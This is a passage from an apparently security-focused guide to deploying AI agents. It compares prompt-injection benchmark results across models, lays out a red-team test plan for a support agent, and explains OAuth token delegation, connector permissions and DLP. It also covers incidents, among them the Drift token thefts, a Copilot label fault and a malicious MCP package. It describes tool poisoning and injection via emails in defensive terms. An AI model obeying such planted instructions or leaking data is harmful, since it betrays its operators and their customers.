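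Fable 5.1 scored 1.0% on the larger version, based on only five successful attacks in 7,124 runs. The lowest score from another developer was 9.2%, for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, and most others fell between 24% and 53%. Most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 were in computer use, where the success rate within 15 attempts was 4.1%. No attack succeeded with ordinary tools, the setting closest to the support agent's.

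The comparison has limits. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their injection filters and the others through their public services, which may have had filters, so that difference doesn't favour Claude. Models that participants attacked directly in the competition tend to score worse, because participants tailored attacks to them, and Anthropic now leaves such models out. The benchmark is also a fixed set of attacks, and the newest Shade results show how much a fixed set can miss.

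That comparison predates GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released two days after Anthropic's September card. Comparing a rate for Astra with Opus 5's 4.8% therefore means comparing separate runs, which may have used different attacks or safeguards. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI describes Astra as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol, but gives no rate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on prompt injection, where a buyer can look for the test behind that statement.

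### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI separates direct attacks, typed into a chat, from indirect ones, hidden in content an agent processes. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that about 0.05% of direct attacks generated by GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against the related model Terra and 2.94% against Luna.

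The success rate of indirect attacks is the relevant one for an agent that reads strangers' emails, and for the earlier Sol model it was about 75 times the direct rate. A buyer who saw only the direct rate would badly underestimate the risk. In October OpenAI reported results for a newer model, GPT-6 Sol. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives its robustness as 99.99% against direct attacks and 97.13% against indirect ones. If robustness means the share of attacks that fail, 2.87% of the indirect attacks succeeded. That would be an improvement on the earlier 3.77%, provided OpenAI used the same test both times.

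These averages aren't comparable with Gray Swan's 15-attempt rates. OpenAI's models also rank differently on the two tests. Of the three, Luna did best in OpenAI's indirect tests and worst on Gray Swan's benchmark, where attackers succeeded against it within 15 attempts 43.9% of the time, compared with 20.0% for Sol.

The ranking of Anthropic's models also reverses between tests. In July, Claude Sonnet 5 had a higher attack success rate than Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark (5.9% against 2.0%) but a lower one in the browser without safeguards (0.93% against 3.70%). A company should therefore give most weight to the test that most resembles its own deployment, and should not assume that a developer's most capable model is the hardest to manipulate.

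Providers also replace models faster than buyers can evaluate them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) came out on 9 November, ten weeks after the Fable 5.1 card, and OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. The rates for earlier models don't carry over to either release. According to the contents of Mowshowitz's review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the new Anthropic card again covers prompt injection in section 5.2, where buyers can check whether the attackers, scenarios and safeguards have changed.

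### From a success rate to a number of incidents

If the support agent reads 1,000 emails a day and one in 10,000 is an attack, it receives 36.5 attacks a year. If each attack has a 0.5% chance of success, the expected number of successes is 36.5 × 0.005, or about 0.18 a year, roughly one every five and a half years.

Now suppose that one person trying to rob the distributor sends 200 malicious emails, a fifth of what the agent reads in a day. If each email independently has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%.

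The two calculations assume the same model robustness but different numbers of attacks, which the provider can't know and the distributor can only guess. If attacks were ten times as common, the first estimate would rise to 1.8 successes a year. If the attack success rate were GPT-6 Sol's 2.87% instead of 0.5%, the original 36.5 attacks would produce about one success a year, although attacks in real emails may be weaker than those in OpenAI's test.

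Real attempts aren't independent, so the simple formula can be far off. In July's computer-use test, 0.54% of 2,800 attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, or about 15. If attempts were independent and succeeded at that rate, a scenario with 200 attempts would have a 66% chance of at least one success, and attackers should have succeeded in about nine of the 14 scenarios. Instead, all the successes came in one scenario, where about 7.5% of attempts worked. In each of the other 13, all 200 attempts failed.

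The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the same pattern for an older model. One very strong attack against Opus 4.5 had a success rate of 4.7% for a single attempt, 33.6% within 10 attempts and 63% within 100. If the attempts had been independent, the last two rates would have been about 38% and 99%, so many of the later attempts probably failed for the same reason as the earlier ones.

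An average success rate of 0.5% per attempt could describe very different situations. For example, one deployment in twenty might have a weakness that gives each attack a 10% chance of success, while the other nineteen are safe. An attacker with 200 attempts would almost certainly succeed against the weak deployment and never succeed against the others. The chance of success against a randomly chosen deployment would then be about 5%, compared with 63% if each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance against every deployment. A company can't tell from the average whether its own deployment is the weak one.

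An attempt's chance of success can also depend on earlier attempts. An attacker who reads the agent's replies can learn from them, which raises the chance that the next attempt succeeds. Repeated attempts also make detection more likely, which lowers that chance if someone is watching and can block the sender. Companies' risks are linked too, because an attacker who finds an email that works can send it to everyone who uses a similar agent. A provider's customers could then all have an incident at the same time, even if each has only one every five years.

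### Is browser injection solved?

After the July results, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* suggested that Anthropic had overcome the biggest security flaw in AI agents. According to the same article, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

There is good reason to take the progress against browser attacks seriously. Without safeguards, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 31.5% for Opus 4.8 to 3.70% for Opus 5 in the same 129 scenarios. With safeguards, no attack succeeded in ten attempts at each scenario. A program checked the outcomes, so the result didn't depend on anyone's opinion of what counted as an attack. In a later test of 110 scenarios, no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 either.

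But even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of what attackers might try, zero successes would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with success in up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios. They aren't a random sample, because testers can include only attacks that somebody has thought of. In September, one attack got past the full safeguards on an older model, Fable 5, after the service had fallen back to Opus 4.8.

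A more serious weakness is that, according to Anthropic, the testers developed the attacks for the September test against Claude Opus 4.7 and then applied them to later models. Nobody reports having spent weeks adapting browser attacks to Fable 5.1 with all its safeguards switched on. In coding, better training for the attacker raised the attack success rate against Opus 5 from 2.68% to 90.93%. Browsing may be different, and the full safeguards are stronger than the probes alone, but the zero result in the September test doesn't show how well they would work against an attacker trained that well.

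Anthropic measured the zero rate in Claude Cowork, its own agent application, with both layers of safeguards on. A company that runs the same model in its own harness may not get those layers, in which case the rates without safeguards are a better guide.

OpenAI's statement fits this evidence better than the word "solved" does. It is also consistent with David C's argument that a model has no equivalent of the parameterised query that fixed SQL injection. OpenAI's statement and the claim that injection is "solved" would be compatible if "solved" meant only that attacks had become rare enough to tolerate, as most people now tolerate spam. But one successful injection could let an attacker copy every customer record, which is far worse than the few seconds a reader loses to a spam message. The evidence that browser injection is under control would be much stronger if outside attackers had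 months to practise against the complete product and still failed repeatedly.

### A test for one's own deployment

No published test includes the distributor's instructions, tools or customers, and an average can hide a weakness in one scenario. The distributor can learn more by attacking a copy of its own agent. The test requires a few weeks, testers who know how injections work, and the provider's permission, since it will look like a real attack.

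1. **Build a realistic copy.** It should use the same model, instructions, tools and safeguards as the live agent. Its customer database holds invented people, and its refund service records payments without making them.
2. **Define success so that software can check it.** Three suitable goals are an undeserved refund, another customer's details in a reply, and a customer record sent to a web address that the testers control. A unique code in each invented record makes leaks easy to detect.
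3. **Cover every way in.** Testers plant attacks in emails, on a mock supplier's page and in a document on the shared drive. Three goals, three ways in and four ordinary customer requests make 36 scenarios. The testers should confirm that the agent actually reads each attack, because an attack it never opens tells them nothing.
4. **Start with known attacks, then adapt.** A fixed set gives a baseline for comparing later versions. After that, testers get 50 attempts in each scenario, or 1,800 in all, and can rewrite an attack after seeing how the agent responds.
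5. **Run ordinary emails too.** A filter that blocks every attack and a fifth of genuine refund requests will not stay switched on for long.

The results should include the share of attempts that succeeded, the number of scenarios with at least one success, and how many attempts the first success took. If the testers fail in all 36 scenarios, the 95% upper limit on the share of similar scenarios where they could succeed is still about 8%. Extra attempts in the same scenarios do little to lower that limit, so a larger budget should go first to new tasks and new entry points.

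Testers should also record whether the model requested the harmful action separately from whether the action went through. Suppose they persuade the model to request a $3,000 refund in six scenarios, and the refund service blocks all six because they exceed the $200 limit. The model failed each time, but the deployment prevented the refunds. If they also persuade it to email another customer's address to a stranger, and the email is sent, the distributor has found a gap that refund limits don't cover.

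The distributor should repeat the fixed set whenever the provider changes the model, a fallback or a filter, and repeat the adaptive part before giving the agent a new tool. Even if every attack failed, that wouldn't justify raising the refund limit, because the testers had only 50 attempts per scenario and a criminal can keep sending emails.

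## Giving agents identities and limited credentials

A patient attacker may eventually manipulate the support agent, so the distributor also has to limit what the agent's credentials allow. A credential is something a program presents to prove who it is or what it may do, such as a password, a key or an access token. An access token lets its holder use a service for a limited time and within stated permissions, called scopes. Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy.

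### Whose identity the agent uses

The quickest way to give an agent access is to let it use an employee's logged-in session, as the warehouse planner's script does. The script can do everything the planner can, including reading the planner's mail, and every order it places appears in the logs under the planner's name. If the script goes wrong, the distributor can't block it without locking the planner out too.

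A service account belongs to software instead of a person. If the support agent, a reporting agent and a stock agent share one, the account needs every permission that any of them needs. The support agent can then change stock levels too, and the logs don't show which agent did what. The account also hides which employee made a request, so someone who isn't allowed to open the payroll spreadsheet could ask an agent whose account has access to it. This is the same problem Hardy's compiler had.

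Service accounts often rely on a static API key, a fixed secret that the software sends with each request. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) calls such keys an "antipattern" for agents because they usually last a long time, are hard to replace and carry no identity. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that attackers can steal keys that are static, shared between agents or poorly protected.

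It is safer for the agent to have its own identity and act on behalf of a named person. Each request carries both identities, and the service can allow only what both are permitted to do. If a supervisor may refund up to $5,000 and the support agent up to $200, the agent may refund up to $200 when it acts for that supervisor. If the supervisor loses the right to issue refunds, the agent can no longer issue them on the supervisor's behalf. The distributor can also block the agent without affecting the supervisor's own access.

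The Better Identity Coalition, an industry group, has asked the US standards agency NIST to support this approach. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the coalition wants standards that verifiably tie an agent to the person who authorised it, without exposing that person's credentials. Someone also needs to be responsible for the agent's separate identity. In Microsoft's identity service, Entra, agents can have a human sponsor, and Help Net Security's *Microsoft Entra pushes passkeys, tightens identity security* reports that sponsorship can pass automatically to someone else when the sponsor leaves.

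The support agent also answers emails at night, when no supervisor is signed in. It can then obtain a token on its own behalf, but no employee's permissions further restrict what it can do, so its own permissions have to be tight enough by themselves. The customer's identity can't provide that restriction, because a customer who sends an email hasn't signed in.

### Delegated access, step by step

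OAuth 2.0 is a widely used set of standards that lets a program use a service on someone's behalf without their password. Suppose a supervisor starts the support agent's shift at 9:00, and at 10:00 the agent handles an email about a $180 valve that arrived damaged.

1. The supervisor signs in to the distributor's identity provider, the system that checks who employees are. Kasselman and colleagues recommend a method that resists phishing, such as a passkey.
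2. The authorisation server, which issues tokens, shows the supervisor what access the agent wants. The supervisor consents.
3. The server sends a one-time code to the harness through the supervisor's browser. The harness proves its own identity and trades the code for an access token. It may also get a refresh token, which it can use to obtain new access tokens without another sign-in.
4. When the model requests the refund, the harness sends its access token back to the authorisation server and asks for one that works only at the refund service and only for this refund. This step is called token exchange, and the standard for it is RFC 8693.
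5. The harness sends the refund request with the new token. The refund service checks who issued the token, whether it is meant for this service, whether it covers this refund and whether it is still valid. The service then applies its own limits of $200 per refund and 50 refunds a day.
6. The refund token expires at 10:10, and the service rejects it from then on.
7. If the supervisor leaves or someone suspects the agent, an administrator revokes the delegation. The authorisation server then refuses to issue any more tokens under it.

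RFC 8693 doesn't require the new token to be narrower than the old one. The distributor has to set that rule in its authorisation server, or the exchange could replace one broad token with another.

Throughout, the harness keeps the credentials out of the model's reach, as Kasselman and colleagues require.

Revocation may not take effect immediately. Many services check a token's digital signature without contacting the authorisation server, so a token revoked at 10:02 could still work until it expires at 10:10. A service can instead check each token with the authorisation server, which makes revocation faster but delays every call and blocks calls when the server is down. Kasselman and colleagues also describe a system that alerts services when they should discard a token. Even with faster revocation, OpenAI points out that revoking a credential doesn't stop work already under way, so an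 incident plan also has to cover stopping that work.

### The refund token

The token for the valve might contain these fields. The names in the first column come from the OAuth standards, which call such fields claims.

| Field | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `sub` | The supervisor | The user whose authority the agent is using |
| `client_id` | The support agent | The program making the request |
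| `aud` | The refund service | The audience, meaning the only service that should accept the token |
| `scope` | Issue a refund | The kind of action allowed |
| `authorization_details` | This order, up to $180 | The limits on this particular refund |
| `exp` | 10:10 | When the token expires |
| `jti` | A unique number | Lets the service recognise a second use |

The scope alone would allow any refund, so the token needs the order number and amount to limit it to a specific one. The service also has to record the token's unique number and refuse to pay on it twice, since the token itself can't prevent someone from sending it again.

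Suppose a thief finds this token in a log file at 10:04. The thief has six minutes to request a $180 refund for one damaged valve. The thief gains nothing if the refund service pays only to the card the customer used, and the service rejects the request if the agent has already made the refund.

If the distributor had instead given the agent a single token that covered all its tools for 90 days, a thief could have copied every customer record on the first day and sent emails in the distributor's name. The thief could also have triggered automatic refunds up to the daily limit of $10,000, for a total of $900,000 over 90 days if nobody noticed. A token stolen at a random time has half its lifetime left on average, which is 45 days for the broad token and five minutes for the narrow one.

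Short-lived tokens give less protection against someone who takes over the harness, because that person could request a new refund token whenever the old one expired. An attacker who manipulates the model doesn't need to steal a token, because the harness will attach a valid one to whatever refund the model requests. In both cases, the refund service's own limits still apply.

The distributor can test the design on a copy of the agent. The distributor should try to use a refund token at the customer database, on another order, for $181, a second time, and after ten minutes. Each of these attempts should fail. The distributor should also revoke the supervisor's delegation and measure how long the last token keeps working.

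### The Salesloft Drift thefts

In August 2025 attackers used stolen tokens to copy data from hundreds of companies. The tokens belonged to Drift, a chat agent that companies put on their websites and connect to systems such as Salesforce, where they keep customer records. An investigation by the security firm Mandiant, published by Drift's owner, Salesloft, found that the attackers had been in Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June. They later got into Drift's cloud environment and took the OAuth tokens that Drift used to connect to its customers' systems.

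Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported that the attackers used these tokens from 8 August to at least 18 August to export data from Salesforce, and that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. The attackers searched the stolen data for passwords and keys to other systems. Cloudflare, one of the affected companies, found 104 of its API tokens in the data. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August.

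The attackers didn't have to manipulate a model or trick any of the affected companies' employees. Multi-factor authentication didn't help because it protects the sign-in, and a service that receives a valid token doesn't require another sign-in.

The best evidence about what would have helped comes from Okta, an identity company that also used Drift and faced the same attack. Okta reported that someone tried to use a stolen token against its Salesforce account and failed because Okta accepted connections only from approved network addresses. This is one company's experience.

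Other controls would probably have reduced the loss. Narrower scopes would have limited the export to the records Drift needed, though for some customers that may still have been a lot of data. If each token had required a private key, the attackers could not have used a stolen token without also taking the key. Short-lived access tokens alone would not have been enough, because the attackers could have used stolen refresh tokens to get new ones. Keeping passwords out of customer records would have made the stolen data less useful for further attacks.

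The distributor faces a similar risk because its support agent's harness runs on a provider's servers. If the provider stores long-lived tokens for all its customers in one place, a single break-in could expose them all. The distributor should ask the provider how long the tokens last and accept them only from the provider's network addresses.

### What MCP requires

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has its own rules for issuing and checking tokens. The current version, set out in *Authorization* (2026), dates from 28 July and builds on OAuth 2.1, a draft update of OAuth 2.0.

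When an agent contacts a protected MCP server without a token, the server rejects the request and responds with where to get a token and which scopes are needed. The agent's software then sends the user through sign-in and consent, and requests a token that names that server as its audience. The server must reject tokens issued for any other server. If it calls another service, the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids it to pass on the token it received, so it must get a separate one. Without this rule, any MCP server that an employee connected could reuse the employee's token elsewhere.

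These are good rules, but a company can't assume that a given MCP server follows them. Authorisation is optional in MCP. The rules recommend short-lived tokens but don't require them or set a maximum lifetime. MCP servers that run on the same machine as the agent normally take their credentials from the local environment instead, and other programs may be able to read them there.

MCP's process for adding permissions also makes it harder to keep tokens narrow. Suppose an agent has permission to read orders and then tries to change one. The server rejects the request and lists the missing scope. The agent's software is then supposed to request a new token with that scope and all those it requested before. This avoids repeated consent screens, but after a long session the agent may hold a token that covers everything it has done that day. For the refund tool, the distributor would do better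 to issue a separate token each time.

The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts MCP, expects refresh tokens to become particularly important because agents can keep working long after the user's last interaction. This is probably true, and it makes them the most important tokens to protect. MCP requires authorisation servers to replace refresh tokens at each use for software that can't store a secret securely, such as a desktop application.

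### Enterprise-managed consent

Under the ordinary rules, each employee approves each connection. A company with 500 employees and ten connectors would need 5,000 approvals, and its security team would have no central record of them. Employees might also connect a personal account to a work tool by mistake.

Cross App Access moves the access decision to the company's identity provider. The draft *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) describes how it works. An employee signs in to an application, such as an AI assistant, through the identity provider. The assistant then requests from it a signed statement, called an identity assertion grant, that the assistant may reach another application on the employee's behalf. If the company's policy allows this, the identity provider issues the statement. The assistant presents it to the other application's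 authorisation server, which applies its own policy and issues an ordinary access token. The employee never sees a consent screen. In the draft's example, the statement is valid for 1,000 seconds, or just under 17 minutes.

In June 2026 the Model Context Protocol (MCP) project declared its version of this, Enterprise-Managed Authorization, stable. Okta was the first identity provider to support it. Claude and Visual Studio Code support it as clients, and Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Figma, Granola, Linear and Supabase support it in their MCP servers. Descope, which sells identity software, has since added support for Cross App Access.

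Some of this support is less mature than the word "stable" suggests. Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors* describes the feature in Claude as a beta, and Atlassian called its own version a private beta. According to Atlassian's *Add Microsoft Entra ID Supportability for Enterprise Managed Authentication (XAA)*, the company had not formally tested or documented the feature with Entra. A company that uses Entra for sign-in should therefore test the whole combination before planning around it.

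Anthropic notes that central consent lets companies use shorter token lifetimes, because renewal no longer interrupts anyone, so a departing employee's access ends sooner. But central consent could also give an employee's assistant, at first login, access to the mailbox, the shared drive and a tool that sends data out. Together these make up the lethal trifecta, and the employee would not have chosen any of them. Administrators should approve combinations of connectors for each group of employees, as well as vetting each MCP server.

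The identity assertion must identify the user and the application, but the field for a separate actor, such as an agent, is optional, and the draft leaves the rules for filling it in to later work. The receiving service may therefore be unable to tell apart two agents that run inside the same application.

Cross App Access would help the distributor's employees when they use AI assistants, but it would do less for the support agent, which answers most emails without an employee present.

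### Workload identity and the IETF draft

The support agent's harness has to prove its identity before it can obtain tokens. If it uses a stored password, anyone who steals the password can impersonate the agent. Workload identity avoids this risk. The platform that runs the program (the workload) checks facts such as which software it is and where it is running, then issues a short-lived credential and renews it automatically. The credential can be tied to a private key, so that a copy is useless without the key.

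SPIFFE, an established open specification, already works this way. The WIMSE working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body, is developing a more general version. According to API Evangelist, a site that follows such standards, WIMSE's architecture draft has been through eight revisions since April 2024, and none of the group's work has become a finished standard.

Kasselman and colleagues, whose employers include Amazon's cloud division, OpenAI and Okta, combine the two approaches. In their draft, workload identity establishes which agent is acting, and OAuth establishes what it may do and for whom. The draft defines no new protocol, so a company can follow much of the advice with existing products. The WIMSE group has adopted the draft, which means it has agreed to work on the text but does not imply approval. A working-group draft replaced the original in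 September.

| Component | Status | Support |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 and token exchange (RFC 8693) | Finished IETF standards | OAuth 2.0 is widespread; buyers should check for token exchange |
| MCP authorisation | Published on 28 July 2026, optional, partly based on IETF drafts | Varies by MCP server |
| Enterprise-Managed Authorization | Stable MCP extension since June 2026 | Okta, Claude (beta), Visual Studio Code and several MCP servers |
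| Identity assertion grant | IETF working-group draft | The products above, and Descope |
| SPIFFE | Established specification from outside the IETF | Already in wide use |
| WIMSE | IETF drafts | Still in development, though compatible with SPIFFE |
| AI agent authentication | IETF working-group draft | Guidance on combining the other components |

IETF drafts expire after six months unless someone revises them. The May version of the identity assertion grant was due to expire on 22 November 2026, so a team that builds on it should look for a newer version and expect details to change. The distributor can issue its ten-minute refund tokens without waiting for any of the drafts, because the standards for those tokens are finished.

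Workload identity lets the platform confirm that the approved harness is running, but it doesn't show whether the model has just read a malicious email. An agent manipulated by such an email still has the same identity.

### A valid token for the wrong action

Suppose a customer who received a working valve emails a photo of a broken one. The model treats the claim as true and submits a refund request. The harness obtains a token for the right order and amount, the refund service validates the token, and the distributor loses $180 even though every identity check worked correctly.

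OpenAI distinguishes a credential from the authority to do a particular task. It suggests creating a token for each task, tied to the agent and to the person or system that started the task. The token would be exchanged for narrower ones as the work proceeds. This would stop an agent answering a question about delivery times from issuing a refund, as long as someone had decided that such a task doesn't include refunds.

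The difficult part is deciding which permissions a task needs, because people describe tasks in ordinary language and something has to turn "deal with this complaint" into a list of permissions. Kasselman and colleagues leave that process out of their draft. If the model that reads the email also chooses the permissions, an attacker who manipulates the model can influence how it interprets the email and which permissions it chooses.

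The distributor can base part of the decision on facts the model doesn't control. For example, the authorisation server could issue a refund token only if the order exists, the carrier has delivered it, nobody has refunded it and the email came from the customer's registered address. These conditions would block refunds for invented orders and other people's orders. They wouldn't show whether the valve was broken, so the distributor would need other checks before larger payments.

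### Chains of agents

An agent's limits can also stop applying when it passes work to another agent. Suppose the support agent sends refund requests to a billing agent. The supervisor may refund up to $5,000, the support agent up to $200 and the billing agent up to $1,000. A refund that passes through all three should not exceed the lowest limit, $200.

If the billing agent uses its own account, the refund service applies that agent's $1,000 limit. A manipulated support agent could then get a refund of five times its own limit by asking the billing agent to issue it. The support agent could instead forward its own token, but then the billing agent would be impersonating it, and the logs would attribute the refund to the support agent.

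Token exchange is better, but it doesn't solve the problem automatically. RFC 8693 lets a token list the agents that have handled a request, with the current one first. But it requires services to base their decisions only on the token's main fields and the current agent, so earlier agents are listed for information only. A refund service that followed this rule would allow $1,000, the lower of the supervisor's $5,000 limit and the billing agent's $1,000 limit. To preserve the $200 limit, the authorisation server has to copy it into the new token at every exchange.

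Expiry times can stretch in the same way. Suppose each token expires ten minutes after it is issued. An agent gets a token at 10:00 and exchanges it at 10:09 for one that lasts until 10:19. Another agent exchanges that one at 10:18 for a token that lasts until 10:28, so the original ten minutes of access have become 28. The authorisation server can prevent this by never letting a new token outlast the one it came from.

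The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to forbid agents from changing their own privileges, and from delegating without approval unless the delegation has an expiry time and a record of who granted what. Delegation through MCP servers also needs checking, because MCP requires a separate token for each onward call but doesn't require that token to carry the original user's limits. The distributor can test its chain by having a copy of the support agent request a $900 refund through the billing agent. If the refund goes through, the chain has not preserved the $200 limit.

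## Controlling data connectors and third-party tools

A narrow token limits which systems the support agent can enter, but if one of them is the shared drive, the agent can reach everything employees have saved there. Some of the agent's tools may also come from people the distributor has never dealt with.

### How a connector finds a document

A connector can retrieve data by live query or from an index of copied documents, and some products combine the two. With a live query, the connector searches the source system each time the agent needs something, and the source system applies its current permissions. With an index, the connector reads the documents in advance, splits them into passages and stores copies of these for searching. An index is usually faster and can match passages by meaning as well as by exact words. But the connector has to copy the permissions along with the text, and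 both copies can go out of date. If a manager removes the sales team's access to a spreadsheet at noon and the index updates at midnight, the team's assistants can still quote the spreadsheet until then.

It also matters whose permissions the connector uses. According to Microsoft, every Microsoft 365 Copilot prompt runs with the permissions of the employee who typed it. Other connectors log in with their own accounts. The support agent's connector does this, so any stranger who writes to the distributor can in effect start a search of the whole shared drive.

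### Files that were open all along

Suppose someone in accounts shares the payroll spreadsheet with the whole company so that one colleague can open it from home, then leaves it in a folder called "Misc". Any employee can read it, but nobody knows it is there. The company later introduces an assistant that searches the drive. When a warehouse worker asks what supervisors earn, the assistant answers from the spreadsheet.

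Limiting an assistant to files its user can open doesn't protect files that were shared too widely. People seldom look through folders they have no reason to open, but the assistant searches all of them for every question. So it can show a worker a sensitive spreadsheet that the worker was unlikely to find alone, and the permission check will correctly allow it because the worker has access.

The distributor should make the repairs in this order:

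1. Clean up permissions, starting with sensitive files that the whole company can open. This comes first because it protects the files from curious employees and from every agent the company might add later.
2. Label the sensitive files that remain. A sensitivity label is a tag such as "Confidential" that other software can act on. Labels are useful for documents that employees need to open but that an AI tool should not process.
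3. Exclude whole sources that the agent doesn't need. In Microsoft 365, Restricted Content Discovery removes chosen SharePoint sites from Copilot's view, and Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) notes that every organisation with Copilot licences has it.
4. Separate reading from writing, with different credentials for each, so that an agent that only looks things up can't change them.

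Cleaning up years of permissions can take months. A company can block the agent from its most sensitive sites on the first day and restore access to each one once its permissions are fixed. Blocking the agent doesn't fix the permissions, so employees and any other agent can still open the files.

The support agent needs only the returns policy, so the distributor can move that document to a separate folder and give the connector read access to only that folder. If only two employees can edit the folder, an attacker also has much less chance of planting instructions there.

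### What data loss prevention can see

Data loss prevention (DLP) software detects sensitive data and blocks its movement. It usually recognises the data by a pattern, such as the format of a card number, or by a label. It could inspect the prompt given to an agent, the content the agent retrieves and the agent's output. Microsoft's documentation for Copilot shows that this coverage can be uneven.

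| Where DLP could look | What Copilot's DLP policies do | What gets past them |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | Block the prompt, or only its web search, if the typed text contains chosen types of data such as passport numbers | Files that the employee uploads with the prompt |
| Retrieved files and emails | Keep the content of items with chosen labels out of the answer | Unlabelled items, calendar invites and emails sent before 2025 |
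| The answer | No condition covers it | Sensitive content that passed the earlier checks |

A blocked file can still appear in an answer's citations, where a title such as "Redundancies, March" can reveal sensitive information. Policy changes can take up to four hours to reach Copilot, so administrators can't rely on them to stop a leak in progress.

Some of these limits are changing. As of April 2026, the documentation restricts the label check to files in SharePoint and OneDrive, but a Microsoft notice in itelio's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* extends it to all storage locations, including local files. The documentation also lists the check on typed prompts as a preview, although Microsoft had announced that it was entering general availability. Administrators should therefore test whether a control works in their own account before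 relying on it.

Data loss prevention (DLP) is most useful against accidents, such as an employee pasting a customer's passport number into a prompt. It is much weaker against an attacker who controls the model, because the attacker can have the model spell out the number in words or encode it as letters so that it matches no DLP pattern.

It also detects the type of data but not whose it is. Nearly every legitimate reply from the support agent contains a name and an address, so blocking addresses would stop the service, while allowing them would let the agent send one customer's address to another. The distributor needs to compare the recipient with the record's owner, and the best place to do that is inside the email tool.

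### The Copilot label fault

In early 2026, Copilot Chat summarised some emails with a confidential label even though customers had correctly set up DLP policies to stop it from processing them. Customers first reported this on 21 January. Microsoft issued service advisory CW1226324 on 3 February and was rolling out a fix by 10 February. According to the advisory, as quoted by Office365ITPros, a "code issue" let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their labels. Other folders did not appear to be affected.

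In a statement in ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, Microsoft said that the fault gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorised to see, and that its access controls and data protection policies "remained intact". It acknowledged that Copilot should have excluded the emails. The claim about access is plausible, since the user had written the emails. But companies use these labels to keep Copilot away from material that its user is allowed to open, so intact access controls don't make up for the failure to exclude it. A summary can also end up in an unlabelled document. And in an attack like EchoLeak, an outsider might extract anything that enters Copilot's context.

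Nobody outside Microsoft knows how long the fault existed before customers noticed it. Office365ITPros asks whether it had always been there or was introduced by a later change, and points out that Sent Items is an obvious folder to test. An administrator who reviewed the policy settings during those weeks would have found nothing wrong.

Testing Copilot's behaviour would have revealed the fault. The site's author sent a message about an invented "Project Bunny", labelled it confidential and asked Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found a reference but could not disclose the content. The fix had already reached the author's account, so this reply shows how Copilot responds when the control works. A company can plant a similar message in each folder and site that its policy covers, and ask Copilot about all of them every week.

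### Comparing administrators' settings

Microsoft 365 Copilot's settings mostly let administrators control which items the assistant may use. With Anthropic's Claude, administrators can control which connectors an employee's assistant may reach at all, using central authorisation through the company's identity provider.

| | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Claude with central authorisation |
|---|---|---|
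| Whose access applies | The employee's | The employee's, if company policy allows the connection |
| What an administrator can exclude | Labelled files and emails, SharePoint sites | Whole connectors, for chosen groups of employees |
| Status | Label checks generally available; some prompt checks in preview as of April 2026 | Beta |
| What remains to be done | Finding and labelling sensitive items | Cleaning up permissions inside each connected system |

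These settings don't replace one another. A DLP policy written for Copilot covers Copilot and Copilot Chat, so a company can't assume it will also apply when Claude reads its SharePoint sites.

Microsoft doesn't allow one rule to combine a label condition with a data-type condition, so an administrator who wants both has to write two rules. Details like this determine what a policy blocks, but they rarely appear in product comparisons. A buyer considering ChatGPT, Gemini or another assistant should ask for the same four answers, and should also ask whether an administrator can let a connector read but not write.

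### Hidden instructions in third-party tools

Agents get outside tools from MCP servers, plugins and skills. Plugins are installable bundles that add tools to a product, and skills are sets of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular job. All three carry the usual risks of downloaded software, and because the model reads some of the supplier's text, that text can also influence what the agent does.

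In tool poisoning, an attacker exploits this by hiding instructions in a tool's name or description. Suppose the distributor adds a parcel-tracking tool whose description ends with an instruction to copy the customer's full record into the "notes" field of every request. The employee who approves the tool sees only "Track a parcel" in a menu. The harness puts the whole description into the prompt, so the instruction can influence the model even before it calls the tool. Kim and colleagues also count malicious code inside the tool as part of this attack.

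A tool's misleading description can do harm even if it contains no hidden command. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, so an agent could pick a bad tool over a good one. Tools can also return arbitrary instructions to the model in their results, so reviewing their descriptions isn't enough.

Skills are harder to inspect for hidden commands because they consist largely of instructions to the model. OpenAI advises companies to prefer skills that they own, with known reviewers and dependencies, over uncurated downloads. It considers scanning helpful but no substitute for knowing where a skill came from.

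### The postmark-mcp package

Postmark, an email delivery service, publishes an official MCP server on GitHub that lets AI assistants send email. A developer called "phanpak" copied its code and published it under the same name, postmark-mcp, on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. Koi, the security company that discovered the email theft, reports that versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked as users expected. Version 1.0.16 added a hidden BCC that sent copies of agents' emails to an outside address.

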